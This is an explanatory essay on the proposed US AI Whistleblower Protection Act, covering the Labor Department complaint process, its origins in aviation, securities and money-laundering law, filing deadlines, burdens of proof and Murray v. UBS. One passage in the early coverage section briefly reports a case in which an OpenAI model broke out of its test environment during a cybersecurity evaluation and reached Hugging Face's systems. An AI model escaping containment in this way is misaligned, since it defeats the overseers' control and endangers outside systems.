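# The Labor Department complaint process and the move to federal court as an enforcement model for AI whistleblowers

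## What the bill would create and where its procedure comes from

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill (S. 1792) with a House companion (H.R. 3460), would give people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) a legal remedy when an employer punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation of federal law. An employee would file a complaint with the US Department of Labor, which would investigate and decide the case under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers in 2000. The bill would not create a new agency. Under what employment lawyers call the kick-out, an employee could sue in federal district court instead, with a right to a jury, if the Department had issued no final decision after 180 days.

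### What a retaliation claim decides

Retaliation is harm an employer does to a worker for making a report that the law protects. It includes dismissal, demotion, threats and blacklisting with other employers. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells her manager that too many staff accounts can access the company's newest model, so an outsider could copy it. A month later the company dismisses her and gives poor performance as the reason. If she brings a retaliation claim over the dismissal, whoever decides it must determine whether her report played some part in the company's decision and what she lost as a result. If she wins, she gets her job back and her lost pay, but nobody orders the company to close the accounts.

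She also need not have been right about the accounts. Under the bill, it is enough that she reasonably believed she was reporting something it covers, so the Department could find for her even if the company's security was sound. If the company proved that it would have dismissed her anyway, the Department could find against her even if the security flaw remained. Acting on the warning is up to the manager, agency or congressional committee that received her report, and the bill gives none of them a new duty to look into it.

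Such a law benefits the public indirectly, because people who expect protection are more likely to speak. The Office of Senator Chris Coons made this case for the bill in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), arguing that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies deter current and former employees from going to the government.

### Whom and what the bill covers

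The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors against almost any business that pays them for work. Their reports must concern an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or a supervisor or someone else in the company with authority to deal with the problem, but the bill does not list journalists or the general public as recipients.

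The wording about danger matters most for AI, because much of what worries people inside the industry breaks no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that thirteen current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. They also describe a more recent case, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. The bill probably would, but strictly it protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. It might not protect an employee who reported a danger that the company was already handling well, unless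 it was reasonable to believe otherwise.

Six senators, led by Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page on a bill-tracking site, showed no later action in June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons tried another way. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, and Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to the bill's. (They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the bill as introduced already covers them.)

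Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News's *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a version from the full House with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed. The amendment's outcome was undecided at that point, and the bill itself remains a proposal.

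### The route from complaint to court

The bill mentions only the Secretary of Labor, but the Secretary has delegated whistleblower cases to three bodies inside the Department, and a contested complaint can pass through all of them. The fullest guide to this process is OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025), a rule implementing a law that borrows the same aviation procedure as the bill.

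A complaint goes first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces for safety and also investigates retaliation complaints under 25 whistleblower laws. OSHA notifies the employer, takes a written response, hears from witnesses and then issues written findings on whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. If it finds for the employee, it also issues a preliminary order, which can include reinstatement before a hearing.

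Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Labor Department. The judge takes evidence from both sides and decides the case without deferring to OSHA's findings. If nobody objects in time, OSHA's order becomes final and no court can review it.

The side that loses before the judge may appeal to the Administrative Review Board, which decides on the Secretary's behalf. The Secretary may then review the Board's decision, according to OSHA's fact sheet for aviation workers. After that, the case can go to a federal court of appeals, either in the circuit where the retaliation allegedly happened or in the one where the employee lived at the time. The court reviews the Department's decision on the existing record without holding a trial, so an employee who stays on this route does not get a jury trial.

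The kick-out provision lets the employee bring the claim in a federal district court, a trial court with witnesses and jurors, if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. The employee loses this option if the employer shows that the employee caused the delay in bad faith. The employer has no equivalent right to move the case. A final decision is one that ends the case inside the Department, so findings from OSHA do not block the move to court while an objection to them is pending.

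### From airlines to money laundering

The procedure began with the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, or AIR21, which became law on 5 April 2000. OSHA (2002), in its rule under the act, described the whistleblower section as protecting employees of air carriers and of their contractors and subcontractors. OSHA's copy of the current statute, *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, shows that much of the modern procedure was there from the beginning. Subsection (b) sets out the complaint, the investigation, the preliminary order, the hearing and the appeal. It also contains the rule of proof that employees value most, which requires only that the report was a "contributing factor" in what the employer did.

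AIR21 has no kick-out, so an airline mechanic whose case stalls in the Department has to wait and cannot move it to federal court. The statute does set time limits. It allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 days for objections and 120 days after the hearing for a final order. That is 210 days without the hearing itself, which has no set deadline and is required only to be expeditious.

Congress added the option of moving to federal court two years later in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which it passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. SOX protects employees who report fraud at public companies. It sends their complaints through AIR21's subsection (b) and lets them go to district court after 180 days. Because that is shorter than the 210 days described above, an employee whose case goes to a hearing can move to court before the Department is late by AIR21's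 timetable. In 2010, Congress amended SOX to give employees 180 days to file instead of 90 and to add an explicit right to a jury.

The third law, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 (AMLA), is the most similar to the bill. Congress passed it as part of that year's defense bill, and Grassley and Coons also chose a defense bill for their amendment. AMLA kept SOX's 180-day kick-out and the right to a jury trial. It doubled the back pay and set outer time limits on the court action of six years from the retaliation, three years from discovery of the key facts, and ten years in any event. Congress had already used the doubled pay and the same three limits in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 for people who report securities violations. AMLA therefore combines a procedure that came from aviation law through SOX with the larger award from securities law.

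Section 3(b), the bill's enforcement section, follows AMLA almost clause by clause. In the copy of the statute at OMB.report, *Anti-Money Laundering Act*, an individual may sue if the Secretary has issued no final decision within 180 days, unless the employer shows that the "bad faith of the claimant" caused the delay. The U.S. Senate text of the bill repeats the clause but changes "claimant" to "covered individual". The sentence granting a jury trial and the six-, three- and ten-year limits are the same in substance. Both texts give a successful employee reinstatement with seniority, twice the back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. Both also adopt AIR21's subsection (b), "including the legal burdens of proof". AMLA applies the "requirements" of that subsection, while the bill uses SOX's phrase, "rules and procedures".

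The bill and AMLA differ mostly in provisions peripheral to section 3(b). AMLA forbids officials to disclose information that could identify a whistleblower, and it preserves the person's rights under other federal or state laws. The bill has neither clause, and it lacks the cash awards that a separate part of AMLA's whistleblower section offers for useful information. AMLA excludes employees of many insured banks and credit unions, whom other statutes cover, while the bill exempts no class of employer. The bill's ban on waivers is also slightly wider. AMLA bars agreements that require arbitration of future disputes, and the bill extends the ban to mediation and any other private process that an employee would have to finish before seeking relief.

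| Law | Time to file with the Department | Kick-out | Jury right | Back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (2000) | 90 days | None | No | Single |
| SOX (2002, as amended in 2010) | 180 days | After 180 days | Yes | Single, with interest |
| AMLA (2020) | 90 days, taken from AIR21 | After 180 days | Yes | Double, with interest |
| The bill (proposed) | 90 days, taken from AIR21 | After 180 days | Yes | Double, with interest |

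The deadline for the Labor Department complaint, shown in the first column, is easy to miss because the bill doesn't state it and only cross-references AIR21. A reader who saw the six-year limit on court actions could easily mistake it for the time allowed to complain. The bill also allows less time to complain than SOX does.

### Why Congress keeps reusing the model

One reason is the low cost to the employee. OSHA charges nothing to receive a complaint and does not require a lawyer, and AIR21 lets another person file on the employee's behalf. AIR21 requires an initial showing that the report contributed to the employer's action, but a complaint with little detail need not fail at once, because OSHA's AMLA rule reads that requirement as one that interviews with the employee can help to meet. The employee also risks little by filing, since an employer that defeats a frivolous or bad-faith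 complaint can recover at most $1,000 in attorney fees in the Department's process.

An employee who has just lost a salary also gets a government investigator on the case before paying for any litigation. The investigator invites the employer to respond in writing. Because the investigator is neutral, the employee gets less help than a lawyer would provide, but the process can still bring out the employer's reasons early, when a settlement is cheap for both sides.

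The borrowed procedure is attractive to Congress because its rules already exist. One cross-reference in section 3(b) brings in the notice, investigation, hearing, appeal and burdens of proof, along with two decades of decisions interpreting the text. OSHA issued its AMLA rule on 14 January 2025, four years after AMLA became law, and matched it to its other whistleblower rules as far as the statute allowed. Employees could file complaints without waiting for the rule because the borrowed subsection had set the steps and time limits from the first day. A bill that created its own tribunal for AI cases would have no established procedure to rely on in the meantime.

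The bill omits a useful part of the aviation procedure. AIR21 requires the Department to notify the head of the Federal Aviation Administration of every complaint, so the agency that can ground an aircraft learns what the mechanic alleged. Under OSHA's AMLA rule, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network receives copies of complaints and findings, and the Treasury may take part in cases before the judges and the Board. The bill requires notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer, but does not designate a government agency to receive a copy. OSHA could choose one by rule, as it did for money laundering. Otherwise, the Labor Department would learn about the unsecured accounts from the engineer's complaint about her dismissal but would have no power to do anything about them.

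## Filing the complaint in time

If the bill is law by 2027 and, on Thursday 1 April of that year, the company dismisses the engineer who warned about its staff accounts, she will have until Wednesday 30 June to complain to the Labor Department. If she misses that deadline, she will probably lose the whole claim, including the chance of a jury trial, however good her evidence is.

### Where the 90 days come from

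The bill takes its filing deadline from AIR21's subsection (b). The first sentence of that subsection, in OSHA's copy, requires filing "not later than 90 days after the date on which such violation occurs". At this stage, the U.S. Senate text changes only who receives notice of the complaint, so the 90-day deadline stays the same.

OSHA read AMLA's cross-reference the same way in its rule on that law. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) listed a 90-day filing deadline for AMLA complaints more than two years before the rule came out. The bill's slightly different wording is unlikely to change the result, because a filing deadline is a rule of procedure on any ordinary reading.

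Most of the laws that OSHA enforces allow more time to file. Of the 25 in the manual's table, 14 allow 180 days and only three allow 90. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which protects people who complain about hazards in their own workplace, allows only 30 days.

| Time to file | Laws | Last day after a dismissal on 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Section 11(c) and six environmental laws | 3 May 2027 |
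| 60 days | The law on safe shipping containers | 1 June 2027 |
| 90 days | AIR21, AMLA, the law on asbestos in schools, and the bill if enacted | 30 June 2027 |
| 180 days | SOX and 13 others | 28 September 2027 |

These are calendar days, but a period that ends on a weekend or federal holiday extends to the next business day. The first two dates fall slightly late because 1 May 2027 is a Saturday and 31 May is Memorial Day.

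Congress can adopt the aviation procedure without its short deadline. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act, which protects people who report price fixing and similar crimes, became law nine days before AMLA and uses the same procedure. It gives employees 180 days to file a complaint (OSHA, *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints*, 2023). The bill's sponsors could set the same deadline by adding one line.

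### When the clock starts and what pauses it

The 90 days start when the employer has made its decision and told the employee, regardless of her last day at work. OSHA takes this rule from the Supreme Court's decision in *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980). If the company had told the engineer on 1 April that her job would end on 30 April, her deadline would still be 30 June. The 90 days can also start without a formal notice, once she reasonably should have known of the decision. A separate act of retaliation has its own 90 days. If, on 1 September 2027, the company warned another AI developer against hiring her and she heard about it that day, she could file a complaint about the warning until 30 November.

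Some events pause the filing period (tolling). OSHA extends the deadline by the number of days the employee could not file. If a serious illness left the engineer unable to file from 10 to 29 May, she would have 20 more days, until 20 July. Under the manual, debilitating illness and natural disasters are grounds for tolling, though they are better suited to 30-day laws than to 180-day ones. A 90-day law falls between the two, so she would be unwise to count on the extra time.

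Concealment is another ground for extending the deadline, but only if the employer hid the harmful act itself, for instance by putting a note in an employee's file that rules out promotion, or by announcing a layoff and then rehiring everyone who had not made a report. Lying about the reason is not enough. The engineer's company told her she was dismissed for poor performance. If she found an email in August showing that her warning was the real reason, the discovery would not reopen the 90 days.

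An employee can also miss the deadline while negotiating severance. OSHA may extend the deadline if an employer repeatedly assured the employee that she would get her job back, but not because settlement talks are ongoing. An employee who wants to keep negotiating needs a written agreement with the employer to extend the filing deadline, which OSHA will honor. Starting a private lawsuit, a grievance or an arbitration does not pause the deadline either. The bill would void contract terms that force an employee into arbitration first, but an engineer who went to arbitration anyway could miss the 90-day deadline while the arbitration was under way.

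OSHA may also accept a late complaint from an employee who complained of retaliation to the wrong agency within the 90 days, if that agency had no power to give her a personal remedy. The manual's example is an airline worker who complains to the Federal Aviation Administration. This exception could matter for AI employees, who may not know which agency handles retaliation complaints. It would not help someone who had reported only the danger and not the retaliation. Ignorance of the deadline is not an excuse, which is hard on employees when the deadline is in an aviation statute.

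The manual's list is guidance for OSHA staff and creates no rights. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) refers readers to the published regulations and the Administrative Review Board's decisions for the Department's official position. A judge could apply any of these grounds more strictly than an investigator would.

### What to file and who sees it

An employee can file a complaint in any language by telephone, in writing, at an OSHA office or through the online form. OSHA staff will write down a spoken complaint. The date of the call, email or postmark counts as the filing date, so a telephone call on 30 June would be in time.

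The complaint should identify the employee, the employer, the workplace and the job. It also needs some detail on four points:

- what she reported;
- how the employer knew or suspected that she had reported it;
- what the employer did to her, and when;
- why she thinks the report was at least part of the reason.

The engineer could cover all four in a short paragraph about her warning to her manager and her dismissal a month later. If she left something out, an investigator would ask for it in a screening interview. OSHA keeps the original filing date while it waits for missing information, but may close the complaint if she does not supply that information within a reasonable time, usually 10 days.

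A whistleblower should take care over whom she names in her complaint. Under the Labor Department's manual, investigators should include every relevant employer, such as a staffing agency and the company where she actually worked, unless she refuses. Many laws also allow claims against the individual manager who carried out the retaliation. Leaving someone out can lead to a dispute over whether she took her claim against them through the Department, which she must do before going to court.

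Once OSHA opens an investigation, it sends each party a copy of the complaint, redacting the employer's copy where appropriate. It also asks the employer for a written position statement and tells it to preserve emails and other records. OSHA can delay notifying the employer if another agency is about to inspect it and the notice would give advance warning.

If an employee files late, OSHA will offer to close the complaint without opening a case. If she agrees, the employer never receives the complaint, but she gives up the right to challenge the decision. If she refuses, OSHA opens the case and dismisses it, and the employer gets a copy of the complaint. She can then ask an administrative law judge to decide whether the filing deadline should have been tolled (paused). An employee with a serious argument for tolling should therefore refuse the offer.

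### Why an employee might use several laws

The same facts can support claims under more than one law. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, employees of publicly traded companies with AI products may have a SOX claim if their reports concern securities or shareholder fraud. If the engineer's company was publicly traded and had assured investors that its models were secure, her warning about the accounts might qualify. She would then have until 28 September to file under SOX. A July complaint that was too late under the bill could still go ahead as a SOX case, though with single rather than double back pay.

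A claim under a second law also protects an employee against uncertainty about what the bill covers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of suggested amendments, that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that courts will need years to settle its meaning. An employee whose report depends on that phrase would be safer with a claim under a law that doesn't use it.

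She does not have to identify the right statutes. OSHA must work out which of its laws a complaint falls under and process it under each of them. But it can do so only from the facts she provides, so a complaint that never mentions investors is unlikely to become a SOX case. Some state whistleblower laws allow punitive damages, which the bill does not mention, but OSHA does not enforce state laws, so she would have to pursue those claims elsewhere.

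### The separate limits on going to court

The bill's time limits measured in years apply only to the court action. An employee may not sue "more than 6 years after" the violation or "more than 3 years after" she knew, or reasonably should have known, the "facts material to the right of action". A lawsuit must meet both limits, so the earlier date governs. The engineer knew on 1 April 2027 that the company had dismissed her a month after her warning, so her three years end on 1 April 2030, before the six-year limit of 1 April 2033. Another clause bars any action more than ten years after the violation.

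Summaries of the bill disagree about the time limit. Gitau and colleagues describe it as six years or three years, "whichever is later", with a cap of ten, which would give the engineer until 2033. The bill does not contain that phrase. Congress has used similar wording in section 3808 of title 31 of the US Code, on false claims against the government, which combines the same three periods but expressly allows "the later of" the first two. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a campaign page, describes "a minimum of three years" that can be longer in some cases. That fits the bill's text better, since late discovery of the facts can extend the period from three years to as many as six.

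There is a reasonable argument for the longer reading, however, because courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. If the six-year bar always applies, a lawsuit that breaks the ten-year limit is already at least four years late, so the ten-year clause does nothing. In explaining the matching limits in AMLA, OSHA repeats the "or" and omits the ten years, which suggests the shorter reading, but it does not discuss this problem. The earlier date is safer for an employee unless a court has held otherwise.

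On either reading, the extra years do not help someone who missed the 90-day deadline. The bill allows a suit in federal court only when the Department has gone 180 days from "the filing of a complaint" without a final decision, and that period never starts for an engineer who never complained to the Department. Filing late is unlikely to help. Suppose she first complained on 1 August 2027 with no ground for tolling. OSHA would dismiss the complaint, and if she did not object within 30 days, the dismissal would become a final decision and she could not go to court. If she did object and the case was still undecided 180 days after she filed, she could try to sue, but the company would argue that she had never made a valid complaint.

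Some published advice is therefore risky. The National Whistleblower Center praises the court limits for giving whistleblowers "ample time to secure new employment" before they sue, but its page doesn't mention the 90-day filing deadline. The comparison table by Gitau and colleagues also lists only the court limits. An employee who relied on either could spend more than 90 days looking for work and lose her claim.

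The three-year limit restricts how long an employee can wait for the Department before moving to court. The engineer files on 1 June 2027, 29 days before the deadline, and the 180 days end on Sunday 28 November. If she has no final decision by then, she can sue from the next day until 1 April 2030, about two years and four months. The bill has no clause that pauses the three-year period while the Department works on her case.

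She is also unlikely to get more time by arguing that she learned the facts later. Her complaint of 1 June had to explain why she thought her warning contributed to the dismissal, so she could hardly claim to have discovered this in 2029. The six-year limit matters mainly when an employer hides what it did. If the company had secretly blacklisted her on 1 April 2027 and she found out on 1 April 2031, tolling could give her until 30 June 2031 to complain to the Department. She would have to sue by 1 April 2033, six years after the blacklisting, even though three years from her discovery would run to 1 April 2034.

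## The investigation and what each side must prove

After the engineer files on 1 June 2027, OSHA interviews her. It can investigate only if her account, taken as true, makes the initial showing AIR21 requires, that her warning contributed to her dismissal. It then has the rest of the 60 days AIR21 allows to issue findings.

### From screening to findings

During screening, an investigator checks that the law covers both the employee and the employer and that the complaint is complete and on time. Under OSHA's manual, the agency may open a case while coverage is still uncertain to get the facts from the employer. A contractor might need this if she does not know which of several companies legally paid her.

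OSHA then dockets the complaint, meaning it opens a case and writes to both sides. The employer has 20 days to respond. OSHA can extend that deadline, but should then offer the employee similar extra time for her reply. OSHA asks each side to send the other a copy of everything it submits. If one side doesn't, OSHA generally sends the other a redacted copy.

Where OSHA offers mediation, its letters also include a form for requesting it. Mediation is optional, so the bill's ban on forced mediation would not affect it. A settlement at this point ends the case without findings.

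If the case continues, the investigator should not rely on the employer's position statement unless evidence supports it or nobody disputes it. The employee gives her rebuttal in an interview, or in writing if OSHA has already interviewed her in full. Investigators interview non-management employees in private, without the company's lawyer. The lawyer can usually attend interviews with current managers, but a manager who wants to help the employee can ask to be interviewed without the lawyer.

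Investigators have much less power to obtain documents. The manual lists only three laws under which OSHA can issue subpoenas: Section 11(c), the law on asbestos in schools and the Affordable Care Act. AIR21 and AMLA are not among them, and the bill adds no such power. If the company refused to hand over the engineer's personnel file, OSHA could infer that the file would hurt the company's case but could not force the company to produce it.

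The timetable is tight even if everything happens on schedule. If OSHA notifies the company on 10 June, the position statement is due on 30 June. OSHA aims to interview the employee within 30 days of receiving that statement or within two months of docketing, whichever is sooner, so the engineer's interview could be as late as 30 July. The 60 days end on 31 July, which would leave one day for the remaining witnesses and the written findings.

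After the 60 days, she can ask OSHA to stop investigating and issue findings based on the evidence it has. OSHA may agree if that evidence does not indicate a violation, or if her case is already so strong that further investigation is unlikely to change the result. The request could get her to a judge sooner, but it is risky if her best evidence is still in the company's files.

Before issuing findings, the investigator holds a closing conference with the side that is about to lose, and that side can offer new evidence. A supervisor reviews the investigator's report, and OSHA consults the Department's lawyers before finding for an employee. If OSHA plans to order reinstatement, it must first tell the employer the substance of the evidence, and the employer normally has 10 days to reply.

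*Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, describes a process in which successful complaints go to government lawyers, who decide whether to sue for the employee. That is the procedure under Section 11(c). Under AIR21 and the laws that borrow from it, OSHA issues the findings and the order itself and normally takes no part in a later hearing, so the engineer would have to argue her own case there.

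### The four elements of the claim

The four points that a complaint should cover are also the elements that the employee must establish to win.

**Protected report.** Under the bill, the engineer needs a reasonable belief that she was reporting a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire the model. She does not have to show that a theft happened or was likely. OSHA's AMLA rule requires that an employee actually held the belief and that it was reasonable for someone with the same training and experience who knew the same facts. Experts are therefore held to a higher standard. If the accounts could only send the model questions, not download it, a salesperson's mistake about them would be easier to excuse than a security engineer's.

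The bill protects only a "lawful act". If the engineer had copied the model to prove that an outsider could do the same, the company could argue that the copying was theft. She would be safer describing the problem in writing. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, points out that the bill does not protect people who refuse to do something unlawful, although AIR21 and several other laws protect some refusals to work. An engineer who refused to release a model she thought dangerous would have to base her claim on what she told her manager about the danger.

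The bill also omits AMLA's express protection for reports made as part of an employee's job. This could matter at AI companies, which pay some people to look for security flaws. The bill's phrase "any lawful act" is broad enough to include their reports, but an employer could argue that Congress left out the express protection on purpose.

**Employer's knowledge.** Someone who made or influenced the decision must have known of the report or suspected it. Suppose a vice president dismissed the engineer on her manager's recommendation, without knowing about her warning. If the manager recommended the dismissal because of the warning, OSHA attributes the manager's knowledge and motive to the vice president. In a small team where everyone knows each other, OSHA can generally assume that the employer knew of the report.

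An **adverse action** is anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting. Dismissal qualifies, and the manual's other examples include a transfer to less interesting work. By the same test, cutting off a researcher's computing resources could count if it ended her project.

OSHA defines a contributing factor, as federal courts commonly do, as one that, alone or with others, "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". Direct proof, such as a dismissal letter that mentions the report, is ideal. Otherwise the investigator looks at circumstantial evidence: how soon the dismissal followed the report, whether managers were hostile to the report, whether they treated similar employees differently and whether their explanation changed.

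### How the burden of proof moves

Under AIR21, the employee must show that her report contributed to the employer's action. If she does, the employer loses unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. OSHA defines clear and convincing evidence as evidence that makes something "highly probable or reasonably certain".

The employee's burden of proof rises as the case proceeds. To get an investigation, she must allege facts and point to some evidence, and a dismissal soon after her report may be enough to suggest that the two are linked. For OSHA to find in her favor, there must be reasonable cause to believe her claim, which the manual describes as somewhat less than she would need at a hearing. An administrative law judge then requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that her report more likely than not contributed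 to the employer's action against her. The employer must meet the clear and convincing evidence standard throughout, and can stop the investigation by meeting it early.

Ordinary employment law is harder on employees. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who says her employer dismissed her for complaining about discrimination must usually prove that it would not have done so but for the complaint, a test the Supreme Court set in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). The employer must give a lawful reason for the dismissal, but it does not have to prove that it would have acted on that reason alone.

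The difference decides cases in which the employer had more than one reason for the dismissal. Suppose the engineer's warning contributed substantially to her dismissal, but there is a 60% chance, on the evidence, that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missed deadlines. Courts do not attach a percentage to "clear and convincing", but 60% is well short of "highly probable", so the company would not meet that standard.

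| Laws | What the employee must show about her report | What the employer must then show | Who wins at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | The employer would not have acted without it | Nothing further | Employer |
| Six environmental laws | It was a substantial factor | It would more likely than not have acted anyway | Employer |
| AIR21, SOX, AMLA and the bill | It was a contributing factor | By clear and convincing evidence, it would have acted anyway | Employee |

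The bill may not secure this advantage in federal court. SOX expressly applies AIR21's burdens of proof to lawsuits. The U.S. Senate text applies them to complaints filed with the Department, but its provisions on court actions cover only the jury and the time limits. An employer could argue that the but-for test applies once the case moves to federal court, because the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report and the Supreme Court has read similar wording to require that test. The engineer could answer that Congress is unlikely to have wanted the same claim to become harder to prove because the Department was slow. A court might well agree with her, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

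### Murray v. UBS

The leading case on the contributing-factor test began at the bank UBS, where Trevor Murray wrote research reports on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Securities rules required him to work independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were asking him to publish reports that supported their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, and he sued under SOX. The Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) recounts these facts and the long dispute that followed.

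A jury awarded Murray $903,300 after a trial in 2020. UBS appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 2022 that court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors they had to find "retaliatory intent" to rule for Murray. The court based this requirement on the word "discriminate" in SOX, although the Fifth and Ninth Circuits took a different view, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

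The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding that a whistleblower does not have to prove that the employer acted out of prejudice or animus. A manager who dismissed the engineer because her warning made him think she would be happier elsewhere could therefore be as liable as one who wanted revenge. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the employee must still show an intent to discriminate. The ruling would probably govern the bill, which uses the phrase "in any other manner discriminate", as SOX does. OSHA already applies the ruling to AMLA.

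UBS had also objected to the jury instructions, an issue the Supreme Court left undecided. The trial judge had told the jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. On 10 February 2025, the Second Circuit ruled by two votes to one that this definition was too broad and threw out the verdict again. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Murray also lost $1.77 million awarded for his legal bills.

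The majority found two faults in the instruction. Jurors might have taken "tended to" to mean they should ask whether whistleblowing is the kind of thing that gets people dismissed, rather than whether it helped get Murray dismissed. They might also have taken "affect in any way" to include effects that did not make his dismissal more likely. The court gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblower's report has changed how the company carries out the dismissal, but it need not be a reason for it. In the court's view, a contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal.

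A note from the jurors shows why the wording could matter. They asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who contributed, even "inactively", and gave "I'm not fighting for him" as an example. The engineer's manager might contribute in this way if her name came up for dismissal and he kept quiet because of her warning. She could win on that evidence even under the narrower test, but she would have to show that his silence helped cause the dismissal.

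Murray asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again. The *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) counted eight circuits that had adopted the definition the Second Circuit rejected. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) argued that the instruction let jurors find the bank liable on too weak a connection, and dismissed the courts' disagreement as "pure semantics". The *Murray Cert Reply* (2025) answered that an appeals court would hardly throw out a verdict over semantics, and that the definition also matters when a judge decides whether a case should reach a jury.

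Murray had the stronger argument in this exchange. The Second Circuit noted that none of the decisions he cited had ruled on the wording of a jury instruction, but its own objection went beyond the instruction. It said in a footnote that it was not persuaded that the broader definition was correct for SOX "in any sense". The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). That refusal sets no precedent and leaves the disagreement unresolved. Nearly 14 years after his dismissal, Murray had won before a jury and in the Supreme Court but had no judgment in his favor.

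If the bill passed, the same evidence could therefore be enough in one part of the country but not in another. Many leading AI companies are in California, where the Ninth Circuit has used the broader definition. An engineer in New York would have to meet the narrower one in court. An email that gave her warning as a reason for firing her should satisfy either definition. The difference would matter most if she could show only that the warning changed how the company handled her dismissal, for example by leading it to send the decision to its lawyers first.

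### Testing the engineer's case

The company says it dismissed the engineer for poor performance. Under the manual, the investigator must test that explanation, and most of the evidence will be ordinary office records.

| Question | Records that could help the engineer | Records that could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Did she make a protected report? | Her message about the accounts, the list of who had access | Proof that she knew the accounts could not reach the model |
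| Did the company know? | Her manager's reply, notes of a meeting about the accounts | A decision to dismiss her that predates the warning |
| Did it take adverse action? | The dismissal letter | A resignation letter that she wrote freely |
| Did the warning contribute? | Messages that link it to her dismissal, a sudden change in her manager's tone | A serious new mistake between the warning and the dismissal |
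| Would the company have dismissed her anyway? | Good reviews, colleagues who did no better and kept their jobs | Earlier written warnings, dismissals of colleagues with similar records |

The investigator would ask whether she had performed badly, what the company did when it first noticed, whether it followed its own disciplinary policy, and how it treated others with similar results. If her work was good, the investigator would also ask whether the company honestly believed it was poor.

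Suppose she made her report to her manager on 1 March 2027. The company produces written warnings from November and January about missed deadlines, a final warning dated 20 February, and records showing that it dismissed two colleagues after the same steps. The timing may still suggest that her report contributed to her dismissal, but the company has a strong case that it would have dismissed her anyway.

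If her January review was good and the first criticism of her work is dated 8 March, the company has little evidence to counter the timing. Its case would be even weaker if it had kept colleagues with worse reviews, or had originally told her that it was eliminating her job.

In a third version, she really had missed deadlines, but her manager wrote to the vice president that "the accounts business" had settled the matter. Both were real reasons for firing her. The manual allows a finding for the employee even if the employer's stated reason is true, as long as her report was another reason. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her for the missed deadlines alone. If it usually gave people in her position another three months to improve, it probably couldn't prove that.

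Employers can object that this rewards an employee who expects to lose her job and files a report first. The reasonable-belief requirement gives them some protection, because an invented danger does not qualify. Records made before the report protect them better. An employer that documented problems with the employee as they arose could meet the higher standard, but one whose managers complained about her only in conversation might lose even if their complaints were justified.

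### Technical and secret evidence

Under the manual, the investigator is "the expert" only on what information a retaliation claim requires and is not expected to understand the technology at issue. According to Conn Maciel Carey, about 70% of the complaints OSHA receives arise under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and the rest are spread over 24 other laws. An investigator with years of experience with injured warehouse workers might never have dealt with access controls on an AI model.

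The legal test keeps some of the technical questions out of the case. The investigator has to decide only whether someone with the engineer's training could reasonably have believed that a thief could take the model, not whether a thief really could have. Interviews with two or three of her colleagues might settle whether her belief was reasonable.

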